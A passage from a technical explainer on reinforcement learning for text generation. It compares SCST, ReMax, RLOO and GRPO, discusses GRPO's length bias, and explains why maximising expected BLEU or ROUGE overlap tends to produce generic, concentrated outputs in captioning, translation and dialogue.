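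MIXER without its baseline raised FC-2K's CIDEr score on the test images from 90.9 to 101.9. Full MIXER, which learns its baseline, reached 104.9, and SCST reached 106.3. A second comparison used an attention model with four random seeds and dropped MIXER's gradual schedule, which turned out to be unnecessary on COCO. Starting from a cross-entropy score of about 98, plain REINFORCE reached 110.4, REINFORCE with a learned baseline 113.2, and SCST 113.8, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.5. Most of the gain thus came from training on CIDEr, even without a baseline. SCST's greedy baseline had only a small advantage over the learned one, though it was significant at the 10% level on every metric except ROUGE.

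SCST's gradients generally varied less than those with a learned baseline, but during the first pass through the data they varied much more, because most sampled captions scored well below the greedy one.

Rennie and colleagues also tracked the entropy of the next-word distribution, which is low when one word takes most of the probability. They stopped one attention model's cross-entropy training early so that it would explore more at the start of reinforcement learning. Their printed captions show how confident the models became. For a photograph of a blue boat on the side of a building, the attention models' top caption after cross-entropy training was "a blue of a building with a blue umbrella on it", with a geometric mean probability of about 0.29 per word. After SCST, the top caption was "a blue boat is sitting on the side of a building", with a mean of 0.82.

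The simpler FC-2K models' confidence also rose, from 0.37 to 0.69, but the caption was still wrong. It first described parked bikes, then a statue of a man on a bike. Beam search added 3.1 CIDEr points to the cross-entropy version of FC-2K and nothing to the SCST version, as one would expect if a single word now dominates at most steps. Researchers dispute whether policy gradients do much more than concentrate probability in this way.

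The same paper trained FC-2K on each of four metrics in turn and scored every version on all four:

| Training | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90.9 | 28.6 | 52.3 | 24.1 |
| Cross-entropy, beam search | 94.0 | 29.6 | 52.6 | 25.2 |
| SCST on CIDEr | 106.3 | 31.9 | 54.3 | 25.5 |
| SCST on BLEU | 94.4 | 33.2 | 53.9 | 24.6 |
| SCST on ROUGE-L | 97.7 | 31.6 | 55.4 | 24.5 |
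| SCST on METEOR | 80.5 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 25.9 |

As with Ranzato and colleagues' headlines, each reward gave the best result on its own metric. Training on BLEU raised BLEU-4 by 4.6 points but CIDEr by only 3.5, and beam search alone had already raised the cross-entropy model's CIDEr by 3.1. Training on METEOR raised METEOR by 1.8 points but lowered the other three scores, CIDEr by more than ten. METEOR weights recall heavily, which may have produced long captions full of likely words, but this is a guess because Rennie and colleagues did not report lengths.

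CIDEr was the best reward of the four. Training on it raised every metric, and BLEU ended up only 1.3 points lower than when training on BLEU itself. Mixing several metrics did no better overall. But all four metrics compare the caption with the same human captions, so their agreement with each other is weaker evidence than agreement with readers would be. Rennie and colleagues offer their own reading of examples as evidence on whether the captions really got better.

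### ReMax and leave-one-out baselines

According to *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (2020), SCST became the standard way to train captioners, and others applied it to summarisation and speech recognition. The paper also reported that a different baseline beat the greedy one without extra computation.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) was at first the usual algorithm for large language models. It limits how far each update can move the model, and it also trains a value model, a second network that predicts the final reward from a partial text. *ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) dropped the value model and subtracted the reward of the greedy reply instead. This is the SCST update with a reward model in place of CIDEr. The value model is typically as large as the language model, so removing it saved about half the memory. ReMax generates a second reply for each prompt.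 On the same hardware, this added about 5 seconds per step, but training one fewer network saved about 27 seconds.

Li, Xu and colleagues found the greedy baseline essential in their tests. Without it, REINFORCE failed to raise the reward of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even though the model had already undergone supervised training. They prove that the baseline reduces variance, but only for one-token texts with a two-token vocabulary, and only while the better token has a probability of at most 0.5.

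On a model with 7 billion parameters, ReMax and PPO reached the same average reward, 5.13. Average reply length rose from 90 after supervised training to 132 with PPO and 178 with ReMax. Li, Xu and colleagues attribute ReMax's longer replies to bias in the reward model's training data. That could explain why both methods lengthened replies, but not why ReMax's were longer than PPO's at the same reward. GPT-4 preferred ReMax's replies to PPO's 63.6% of the time, and the extra length may have helped. *SPPO* (2026) still uses ReMax as a point of comparison, on reasoning models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

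A leave-one-out baseline needs no greedy output. The model samples k texts for one input, and the baseline for each is the average score of the other k − 1. If the scores are 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, subtracting each text's baseline from its score gives credits of +0.20, +0.07, −0.07 and −0.20. These credits always sum to zero. Under SCST, nearly every sample gets negative credit if the greedy output is much better than a typical sample. The model also learns from all k texts, while SCST uses the greedy text only for comparison.

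*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) tested this method, called RLOO, on language models. In the usual PPO set-up, the reward model scores a reply only at the end-of-text token. The researchers therefore saw no reason to estimate the value of partial replies, and treated the whole reply as one action, as SCST does. RLOO beat PPO across their models and data sets, and even a simpler policy gradient beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. They argue that REINFORCE failed in earlier work because the starting models were weak. A pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, which keeps the noise manageable.

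### GRPO and its length bias

GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, also samples a group of outputs per input. It subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

credit = (r − mean) / standard deviation

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that including the sample's own score in the group mean only multiplies every credit by (G − 1)/G for a group of G outputs, even though a baseline is not supposed to depend on the sample. Before the division by the standard deviation, GRPO's credit therefore differs from RLOO's only by a constant factor, which has the same effect as changing the learning rate.

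Dividing by the standard deviation matters more. Scores of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 become credits of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Scores of 0.503, 0.502, 0.501 and 0.500 become the same credits, so a difference in BLEU that no reader would notice can drive an update as strongly as a large one. Liu, Chen and colleagues describe the equivalent problem for right-or-wrong rewards, where questions that the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong gain extra weight because their rewards have a small standard deviation.

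GRPO also averages the loss over the tokens of each output before averaging over outputs, which divides each token's share by the output's length. If a wrong answer has a credit of −1, each token gets −0.01 in a 100-token answer but only −0.0025 in a 400-token one. GRPO therefore penalizes each token less in long wrong answers and reinforces each token more in short right ones.

The net effect depends on how often the model succeeds. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) links hard training questions to longer responses because these questions produce more wrong answers. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) agrees on the direction of the effect but considers it minor in GRPO, because right and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a relative of GRPO that limits updates for whole outputs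 instead of single tokens.

Liu, Chen and colleagues corrected GRPO with Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which drops the division by the standard deviation and divides by a constant instead of each output's length. They compared the two methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned to solve mathematics problems for a reward of 1 or 0. Responses grew under both methods while the reward was rising. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off, which Dr. GRPO largely prevented. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter.

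They found the same division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, although it is not in PPO's formula. The error predates GRPO, so a length change in an older PPO experiment may come partly from the code. SCST's published update and ReMax's algorithm avoid the problem by summing over tokens.

The training runs with and without the correction are much better evidence of the bias than long wrong answers, which don't prove it on their own. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, averaged 8,206 characters when wrong and 4,965 when right. Its base model averaged 1,039 and 621, which is also a ratio of about 1.7. They suggest that harder questions lead to both longer answers and more mistakes.

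DAPO, another variant, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so each token counts equally. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) presents Dr. GRPO, DAPO and RLOO as the main fixes for GRPO. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists seven other methods that omit length normalisation. But correcting the formula does not always stop the growth. In *Sample More to Think Less*, Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues (2025) used DAPO's normalisation and a reward that penalised long correct answers, and responses still grew from 4,000 to 14,000 tokens in 100 steps. They suspect that weighting tokens equally also reinforces long correct answers when a model is already wordy. When they sampled more responses and trained only on the shortest, the growth was 46% to 71% smaller, with no loss of accuracy.

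These experiments rewarded correct answers, not overlap with a reference. With BLEU as the reward, scoring above or below the group's average replaces being "right" or "wrong", and the arithmetic is otherwise the same. If output length changes after GRPO training on BLEU, the cause could be BLEU, the optimiser or both. A second run with Dr. GRPO would help to separate their effects.

### GRPO against SCST for captions

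Liang (2025) compared SCST and GRPO directly in *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning*, with CIDEr as the reward for both. Liang trained a small captioner with a single-layer decoder for 20 passes with cross-entropy, then for either 20 passes with SCST or 5 with GRPO, using five sampled captions per image for GRPO. SPICE, in the last column, compares the meaning of captions by parsing them into graphs.

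| Data and training | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | METEOR | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, cross-entropy | 84.3 | 26.8 | 23.7 | 16.4 |
| COCO, SCST | 97.6 | 30.5 | 23.8 | 16.4 |
| COCO, GRPO | 100.0 | 31.4 | 24.4 | 17.1 |
| Flickr8k, cross-entropy | 34.2 | 14.8 | 17.2 | 10.9 |
| Flickr8k, SCST | 36.6 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 10.6 |
| Flickr8k, GRPO | 38.3 | 16.7 | 17.5 | 11.1 |

GRPO did better than SCST on every metric. On COCO, SCST raised CIDEr by 13.3 points but left SPICE unchanged, and on the much smaller Flickr8k it lowered both SPICE and METEOR. However, SCST raised the SPICE score of Gao and colleagues' stronger captioner from 19.2 to 20.0. Liang also saw SCST's validation scores occasionally collapse during training on Flickr8k, but GRPO's did not.

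The comparison can't identify the cause of the improvement, because GRPO differed from SCST in its baseline, the number of samples, the limit on each update and a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. Liang's version of the formula doesn't divide by caption length, so the bias that Dr. GRPO corrects should not arise. Liang also credits GRPO with more diverse captions, but reports neither a measure of diversity nor the captions' lengths.

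## Why maximising expected overlap favours generic text

SCST, RLOO and GRPO estimate the gradient differently, but all three push a generator towards texts with a high average score. If people would answer an input in many different ways, the text with the highest average overlap with their answers tends to consist of the words those answers share, which usually carry little information. By this reasoning, training on an overlap metric would end with such text if it ran to completion. Researchers dispute how close real training gets to that point and whether its gains come from the reward.

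### Matching people and maximising a score

Let q(y | x) be the probability that a person answers input x with text y. The expected cross-entropy loss is −Σ q(y | x) log p(y | x), which is lowest when the model's distribution p equals q. If 20% of people would give a certain reply, a model that minimises this loss gives that reply a probability of 20%.

Sequence-level training has a different optimum. Write s(y) for the average score of an output y against the human answers:

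s(y) = Σ q(y′ | x) score(y, y′)

Training then maximises J = Σ p(y | x) s(y), a weighted average of the values of s. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so J is highest when the model puts all the probability on the text with the highest s, or divides it among texts that tie for highest. Many data sets have only one human answer per input, a single draw from q, but a model trains on many similar inputs, so in effect it still learns to raise something close to J.

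Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this outcome distribution collapse. Better exploration would not prevent it, because the same text scores highest however the samples are drawn. A better reward would not prevent it either, since even a perfect measure of human preference would rate one text highest. They concede that someone who wants a translation or a summary may care only about the single best one. That person would care more about which text scores highest than about losing the alternatives.

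### Five replies to one message

Suppose someone asks what you are doing tonight, and people are equally likely to give any of five replies. The table gives the single-word ROUGE F1 score, 2m/(c + r), for each reply and for one fragment.

| Output | Cinema | Concert | Home | Not sure | Nothing much | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i am going to | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0 | 0.498 |
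| i am going to the cinema | 1 | 0.667 | 0.364 | 0.364 | 0 | 0.479 |
| i am going to a concert | 0.667 | 1 | 0.364 | 0.364 | 0 | 0.479 |
| i am staying at home | 0.364 | 0.364 | 1 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.425 |
| i am not sure yet | 0.364 | 0.364 | 0.400 | 1 | 0 | 0.425 |
| nothing much | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.200 |

The fragment scores higher than every complete reply, although nobody would send it. At this score, an extra word needs about a 25% chance of matching to avoid lowering the average. "The" and "cinema" each match only one reply in five, so adding them lowers the average.

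A model that copied people perfectly, giving each of the five replies a probability of 0.2, would average only 0.402. Training on this score would therefore move even that model away from human behaviour.

Combining words from different replies can score higher than the fragment, because single-word F1 ignores word order. "I am going to nothing much" averages 0.512, the highest value any text can reach in this example. Some combinations are fluent, such as "Nothing much i am going to the cinema", which averages 0.489, also more than any of the five replies. BLEU's longer n-grams make it harder to score well this way, but stock phrases that several replies share still raise the score.

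The text that overlaps most with the likely replies to one message is generic only if much the same text also overlaps most with the likely replies to other messages. This is often the case in casual conversation, where "i am going to" overlaps with answers to many questions. The less a model can predict about the reply from the message, the more similar its likely replies are across messages, and the closer the best-scoring output comes to being the same text every time.

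### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding applies the same rule without any training. It draws samples from a model and outputs the one with the highest average similarity to the others. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes this as picking the medoid, the most central point in the set. According to *Hyperparameter-Free Approach for Faster Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024), the ideal target is average similarity to what people would write. The distribution of human-written text is unknown, so MBR uses the model's own samples instead.

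Human references are samples from the distribution of human answers, so the optimum of training on overlap with them is the text that MBR would choose if it knew that distribution and could consider every possible text. Ordinary MBR chooses from a limited set of candidates. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023) distinguishes these candidates from the evidence used to score them, though both usually come from the model's samples. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) removes the restriction to sampled candidates by building a response from a structured representation of the samples. The response may differ from every sample, just as "i am going to" is none of the five replies.

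MBR leaves the model unchanged, so it isolates the effect of the score. *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (Müller and Sennrich, 2021) compared decoding methods on the same translation models, scoring up to 100 samples per sentence with different metrics. The table gives the mean number of tokens per translation. chrF compares character sequences, with chrF-2 favouring recall and chrF-0.5 favouring precision.

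| Text | Azerbaijani–English | German–French |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 15.54 | 20.19 |
| Random sample | 15.15 | 19.99 |
| Beam search, length-normalised | 14.45 | 19.62 |
| MBR with smoothed BLEU | 14.41 | 19.55 |
| MBR with METEOR | 15.29 | 20.38 |
| MBR with chrF-2 | 15.88 | 20.89 |
| MBR with chrF-0.5 | 12.99 | 18.02 |

Random samples were close to the human length, and the metric then made the output longer or shorter depending on how it weighted precision and recall. Müller and Sennrich also tried to remove this bias by weighting the two equally, but translations were still shorter than the references on average. The same happens in the five-reply example, where F1 weights precision and recall equally but the fragment has 4 words and the replies average 4.8.

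They found a similar bias in word choice. Random samples contained common and rare words in about the right proportions, but MBR overproduced common ones. They explain this by applying the consensus argument to individual words. A rare word seldom occurs in the other samples, so a text that contains it has less in common with them.

But the text most similar to the other samples can be a good choice. Random samples had the most faithful word frequencies but the worst translation quality. When Müller and Sennrich put untranslated copies of the source into about 10% of the training examples, beam search produced copies about half the time and MBR less than 10% of the time. MBR produced fewer because a copy resembles few of the other samples. Valid translations of a sentence mostly resemble each other, so the text most similar to the rest is usually a valid translation too.

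In *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025) compare conversation to a distribution with two peaks, where the point with the smallest average squared error lies in the valley between them. In one of their examples, a support model had to send a customer either troubleshooting steps for a router or a draft warranty email. Minimum Bayes risk decoding chose a reply that mixed the two, although the instruction was to pick one.

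To measure how common this is, Eikema and colleagues built 3,000 sets of candidate responses, about 350,000 texts in all, each set mixing several kinds of response to the same context. They then checked whether MBR's choice from the whole set was also the most central text of its own kind. For sets that mixed statements, questions, requests and offers, the two matched in 37% of cases with BERTScore as the similarity measure and 41% with BLEURT. Both metrics use neural networks to compare meaning, so the problem isn't confined to metrics that count n-grams. However, they constructed the mixtures deliberately, and a real model's responses may be less evenly divided between kinds.

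MBR's score can also serve as a reward. In *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2026) trained two language models with GRPO, rewarding each sample for its average BLEURT similarity to the other samples in its group. On translation from English into three languages, the average score on COMET, a learned metric not used in training, rose from 0.616 to 0.719. On one-sentence news summaries, the Llama model's ROUGE rose from 0.362 to 0.410. Rewarding agreement among a model's own samples thus brought its outputs closer to human references in two tasks where good outputs resemble each other. The paper reports no human ratings and no measure of genericness.

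### Conditions that weaken the effect

A model can give generic replies without being trained on an overlap reward, as Li and colleagues' film-subtitle model did. Suppose 20% of people asked about their plans answer "nothing much" and the other 80% name one of forty plans, each with a probability of 2%. A decoder that picks the most probable text returns "nothing much", because the specific answers split their 80% forty ways. Sampling at random would avoid this. Beam search also overproduced common words in Müller and Sennrich's experiments, and did so more than MBR.

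Using several references weakens the effect if the metric counts a match with any of them. If all five replies are references and the score is the best match, each complete reply scores 1 and the fragment scores 0.8. BLEU pools the n-grams of all its references, so it also does not penalise a complete reply for matching only one of them, though a blend of several can still score well. CIDEr instead averages over the references, which gives a less noisy estimate of the same expected score but does not change which output maximises it.

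An informative input also helps, even if it doesn't determine the answer. If the cinema reply becomes more likely and the other four share the remaining probability equally, the complete cinema reply has a higher expected score than the fragment once its probability rises from the original 20% to above 27%. In translation and captioning, the input usually makes the next words much more predictable than that.

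Giving rare words extra weight, as CIDEr does, also changes the optimum. Suppose "i", "am", "going", "to", "the", "a", "at" and "not" count a fifth as much as other words in the F1 calculation. The cinema reply then averages 0.350 and the fragment 0.323, so the order reverses. CIDEr uses a different formula, but its weights shift scores in the same direction. The weighting stops preventing fragments from scoring highest once there are enough possible endings, as with the captions that stop after "on a".

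### Concentration in practice

Policy gradient training uses only texts that the model samples. A model that matched the five human replies would almost never stop after "i am going to", so training might never reinforce stopping there, even though doing so would give a higher expected score. Instead, training shifts probability onto fewer of the outputs the model already produces, an effect called concentration here and peakiness in some papers.

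Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive how this happens under exact gradient ascent on a small set of outcomes. For outcomes i and j with probabilities p and credits a (score minus current average),

d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Suppose three replies have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and scores of 1, 1 and 0. The average score is 0.8, so both good replies have a credit of 0.2. For these two replies, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the likelier one becomes more probable relative to the other, even though their scores are equal. This drift slows as the bad reply becomes less probable, because the good replies' credit shrinks, but it doesn't reverse. A real generator shares its parameters across inputs, so the equation is only a guide to its behaviour.

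Concentration of probability on already likely tokens might explain the gains that researchers credit to the reward. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, tested this by replacing BLEU with a constant reward of 1. Without a baseline, REINFORCE then raises the logit of every token it samples. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, nine draws in ten raise the likely token's logit by 0.1 and one in ten lowers it by 0.9, both multiplied by the learning rate. These changes cancel on average, but in a short run the likely token's logit usually rises, because the rare draw that would offset the increases often hasn't happened yet.

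Choshen and colleagues trained a German–English translation model with a BLEU-based reward and with a constant reward. BLEU rose from 30.31 to 30.73 with the BLEU-based reward and to 30.72 with the constant one. Under the BLEU-based reward, the average entropy of the next-token distribution fell from 3.45 to 2.82. More of the reference's tokens ranked first in the model's predictions and fewer ranked second, while the numbers at lower ranks hardly changed.

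Another simulation involved choosing a single token from a vocabulary of 30,715, starting from the probabilities of a real translation model. The reward was 2 for the target token, 1 for the ten tokens that were initially most probable, and 0 for all others. Within 100,000 steps, the target became the most probable token only if it had started in second place. Targets that started below fourth place hardly rose even after a million steps. In the real model, when the reference's token was not already first, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

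The translation result applies less widely than it seems to. The gain was only 0.4 BLEU, so there is little improvement for an informative reward to explain. The simulations assume exactly one correct next token, which is very unlike open conversation. A constant reward would also have no effect under SCST or GRPO, because every sample would receive zero credit. Choshen and colleagues found that subtracting a constant baseline to centre the reward on zero stopped their model from learning, which they took as further evidence that the reward wasn't responsible for the gain.

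In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) repeated the test with more room for improvement. They used BLEU to reward German–English translations of recorded talks, starting from either a model already trained on those talks or one trained on other text. The table gives results for the second model, with a beam of 5 and three runs per reinforcement learning method. Minimum risk training compares several samples for each input, here five.

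| Training on the talks | Rise in top token's probability | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 115% | 20.35 |
| Model's own translations as targets | 99% | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 89% | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward, rescaled to include negative values | 88% | 23.50 |
| BLEU reward minus a running average | 95% | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training with BLEU | 104% | 27.08 |
| Cross-entropy on human translations | 25% | 29.38 |

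The constant reward concentrated probability the most, but its score was identical to the starting model's in all three runs, probably because no later checkpoint did better and early stopping kept the original. The probability of the reference's tokens fell by 0.123 under the constant reward and rose by 0.095 under the BLEU reward. Rescaling the reward added almost a point of BLEU without concentrating probability further.

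Their results on the model already trained on the talks are less decisive. BLEU rose from 34.12 to 34.24 with the plain BLEU reward and to 34.13 with the constant reward. But the constant reward raised the top token's probability by only 1%, compared with 25% for the BLEU reward, so this was hardly a test of whether concentrating probability helps.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that low-ranked tokens can rise. When they sampled at a higher temperature, which flattens the distribution so that unlikely tokens come up more often, more of the reference's tokens left the lowest ranks. Subtracting an average reward also helped. On the unfamiliar talks, however, the higher temperature gave a lower BLEU score (21.58) than a lower temperature did (23.82).

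Kiegeland and Kreutzer agree with Choshen and colleagues that policy gradients concentrate probability. Kiegeland and Kreutzer have better evidence about where the gains come from, at least when a model has something new to learn. Sharpening a distribution without reordering it cannot change greedy output, yet their greedy BLEU rose from 19.74 to 24.31 with the averaged baseline. Choshen and colleagues' warning still applies to small gains on familiar data, where a control with an uninformative reward is an easy safeguard. Neither group asked people whether the translations had improved.

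### Entropy loss in large language models

The same pattern appears when reinforcement learning trains language models to solve problems with checkable answers. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) studies eleven models and three algorithms without a KL penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain. *What Broke & Why* describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

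An approximation from the same line of work, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, restate, relates the change in entropy to the covariance between an output's log-probability and its credit:

change in entropy ≈ −Cov(log p(y | x), credit(y))

Entropy falls when the outputs that the model already favours also score best. An overlap reward seems likely to create this condition, since common phrasing is both more probable and closer to the average reference. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists other proposed causes of falling entropy, including PPO's limit on each update and biases from the network's architecture.

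Concentrating probability on a model's most likely answers can help by itself when those answers are mostly right. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) used low entropy as the only reward and reported better reasoning. However, *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models that lost more entropy were also worse calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy less well.

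GRPO can't learn from identical scores, so the modern counterpart of Choshen and colleagues' constant reward is a random one. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, 2025) reports that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, by 21.4 percentage points on the MATH-500 test, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families often gained nothing. The paper attributes the gain to GRPO's cap on how much one update can raise a token's probability. The cap is proportional to the current probability, so likely tokens can gain more.

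Chen and colleagues dispute this. In their runs on the same model, the cap affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved without it. Entropy fell with the cap and rose without it, so the gains did not depend on the model's outputs becoming more concentrated. On harder problems, the same model made no clear progress under random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) treats the cause as unsettled and gives evidence for another explanation, that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model completed 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.

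Those experiments score answers as right or wrong, whereas Ichihara and colleagues ran the random-reward control on text generation. In translation, it raised average COMET from 0.616 to 0.638, about a fifth of the gain from their consensus reward. In summarisation, it lowered ROUGE for both models, from 0.362 to 0.329 for Llama and from 0.231 to 0.226 for Mistral.

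## What happens to the replies of dialogue models

Under the consensus argument, output should be most generic in open conversation. But chatbots gave dull replies long before anyone trained them with BLEU as a reward, and some of the first researchers to use reinforcement learning on them did so to make the replies less dull. Most of the experiments that followed used other rewards, so the evidence on BLEU itself is mostly indirect.

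### Dull replies from ordinary training

Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, give two reasons why models trained with cross-entropy so often produce "I don't know". Such replies are common in the training data, and they fit many different messages. Lecture slides from Charles University (2025) similarly explain that one input allows too many outputs, so models default to safe replies that suit any context.

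Wang, Liu and Liu (2020), in *Investigating Label Bias in Beam Search for Open-ended Text Generation*, also attribute generic replies to how the models compute probability. At each step the probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to 1, so a specific reply loses probability wherever several continuations are equally good. A stock phrase loses almost none after its first word or two, because each word nearly determines the next.

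One study tested a cross-entropy model on ConvAI2, a collection of small talk. The model ranked the real human reply alongside the 50 sentences from the training data that were most predictable under a general language model, such as "What do you do for a living?" On average, the human reply ranked 44.7th out of 51, whereas random ordering would have put it around 26th. In one example from the paper, the model answered a chat about a turtle and two cats with "What do you do for a living?" The model also assigned higher probability to the texts found by beam search than to the human replies, so a more thorough search would not have helped.

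### BLEU and human ratings of replies

*How Not to Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) is the usual reference for the finding that BLEU correlates only weakly with human ratings of replies, and Wang and colleagues cite it for this. In the same year, Li and colleagues wrote that the value of BLEU for dialogue was widely debated and left it out of their main evaluation.

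Wang and colleagues added a second loss to cross-entropy training to teach the model to score the whole human reply above its own best candidates. One version computes the score from log-probabilities and the other from raw logits. Two people rated 200 replies per system from 0 to 2 on how specific they were and how much sense they made.

| Training | BLEU | Distinct-2 | Specific | Sensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
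| Cross-entropy | 3.97 | 5.87% | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| With whole-reply loss, log-probabilities | 3.16 | 11.03% | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| With whole-reply loss, logits | 2.43 | 12.48% | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| Human replies | – | 28.89% | 1.60 | 1.47 |

BLEU ranks the three systems in the reverse of the raters' order. Wang and colleagues suggest that a generic reply matches the one human reference more often because there are many more ways to be specific than to be generic. The consensus argument would predict this. The whole-reply loss, which doesn't measure overlap, made replies more specific, so training on whole outputs does not by itself make a chatbot generic.

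In *Semantic-Enhanced Explainable Finetuning for Open-Domain Dialogues*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a Chinese GPT-2 model on conversations from the social network Weibo. For a second system, they prevented the same model from ending a reply before the ninth token. Their own system had the same minimum but planned the topic, emotion and type of each reply before writing it. Raters scored 400 replies from each system on a three-point scale. The disagreement between BLEU and the raters could still be partly luck, because there were only three systems and their BLEU scores were so low. In another experiment, BLEU and the raters agreed.

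| System | BLEU-2 | Distinct-2 | Relevant and coherent | Informative | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.0 | 10.42% | 2.08 | 1.84 | 1.81 |
| GPT-2, at least 9 tokens | 5.5 | 8.86% | 2.13 | 1.95 | 1.93 |
| With planning, at least 9 tokens | 6.2 | 11.57% | 2.20 | 2.07 | 1.94 |

Forcing a minimum length raised BLEU and all three ratings but lowered distinct-2. BLEU and distinct-2 changed in the same way with a second base model. Distinct-2 may have fallen partly because the measure drops as texts get longer. BLEU probably rose partly because longer replies incurred less of its brevity penalty, since the human replies averaged nearly 16 characters and the metric counted each character as a word.

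This experiment involved no reinforcement learning, but it confirms for dialogue that a model whose replies are too short can raise its BLEU score just by making them longer. On Weibo, people slightly preferred the longer replies. The planning system shows that replies can be longer without being less varied, but it required extra information about each reply in the training data.

BLEU moved in the opposite direction to the ratings when systems differed in how specific their replies were, but in the same direction when they differed in length. Using a score like BLEU as a reward could therefore improve or worsen replies, depending on whether specificity or length is easier for the model to change.

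### Rewarding a conversation that keeps going

Li and colleagues used policy gradients to make replies less dull, with a reward that has nothing to do with matching a reference. It is a weighted sum of three parts:

- Ease of answering (weight 0.25) is high when a reply is unlikely to provoke a dull response. They wrote a list of eight dull responses, such as "I have no idea", and had a cross-entropy model compute the log-probability of each as an answer to the reply. The reward is the negative of the average, per token.
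- New information (weight 0.25) is the negative logarithm of the cosine similarity between two consecutive turns by the same speaker, so repetition scores badly.
- Coherence (weight 0.5) adds the log-probability of the reply given the previous two turns to the log-probability of the previous turn given the reply, each divided by length. The second term counts against generic replies, since "I don't know" gives no clue to what came before it.

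They started from a model trained by cross-entropy on about 80 million examples from OpenSubtitles, a collection of film and television subtitles, and first trained it on the coherence reward alone, with a schedule like MIXER's. Then two copies of the model talked to each other, at first for two turns and later for up to five, and training raised the total reward of the conversation. The opening messages also came from the subtitles, after they removed those most likely to get a dull answer.

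The table compares the result with the cross-entropy model and with a mutual information model, which reranks the cross-entropy model's candidates by a score similar to the coherence reward.

| Model | BLEU | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Turns before the conversation stalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.17 | 0.0062 | 0.015 | 2.68 |
| Mutual information | 1.44 | 0.011 | 0.031 | 3.40 |
| Reinforcement learning, all three rewards | 1.28 | 0.017 | 0.041 | 4.48 |

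Diversity rose at every step. BLEU fell between the last two models, but the cross-entropy model, the dullest of the three, had the lowest BLEU. In Wang and colleagues' data, by contrast, the dullest model scored highest. The BLEU differences between the three models are small and come from 2,500 message–reply pairs with one reference each, so they are weak evidence either way. The paper reports the number of turns in a conversation but not the length of the replies, and differences in length could explain part of the change in distinct-n.

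The number of turns is also close to what the reward measures. A simulated conversation ended when one side gave a dull phrase from a list of eight or largely repeated itself. The human ratings are better evidence. Judges compared the reinforcement learning model with the mutual information model:

| Question | Reinforcement learning better | Worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which single reply is better? | 40% | 36% | 24% |
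| Which single reply is easier to answer? | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Which five-turn conversation is better? | 72% | 12% | 16% |

People noticed the property that the reward targeted. They strongly preferred the longer conversations but barely preferred the individual replies. A BLEU reward scores individual replies, so it cannot detect improvements that appear only over a longer conversation.

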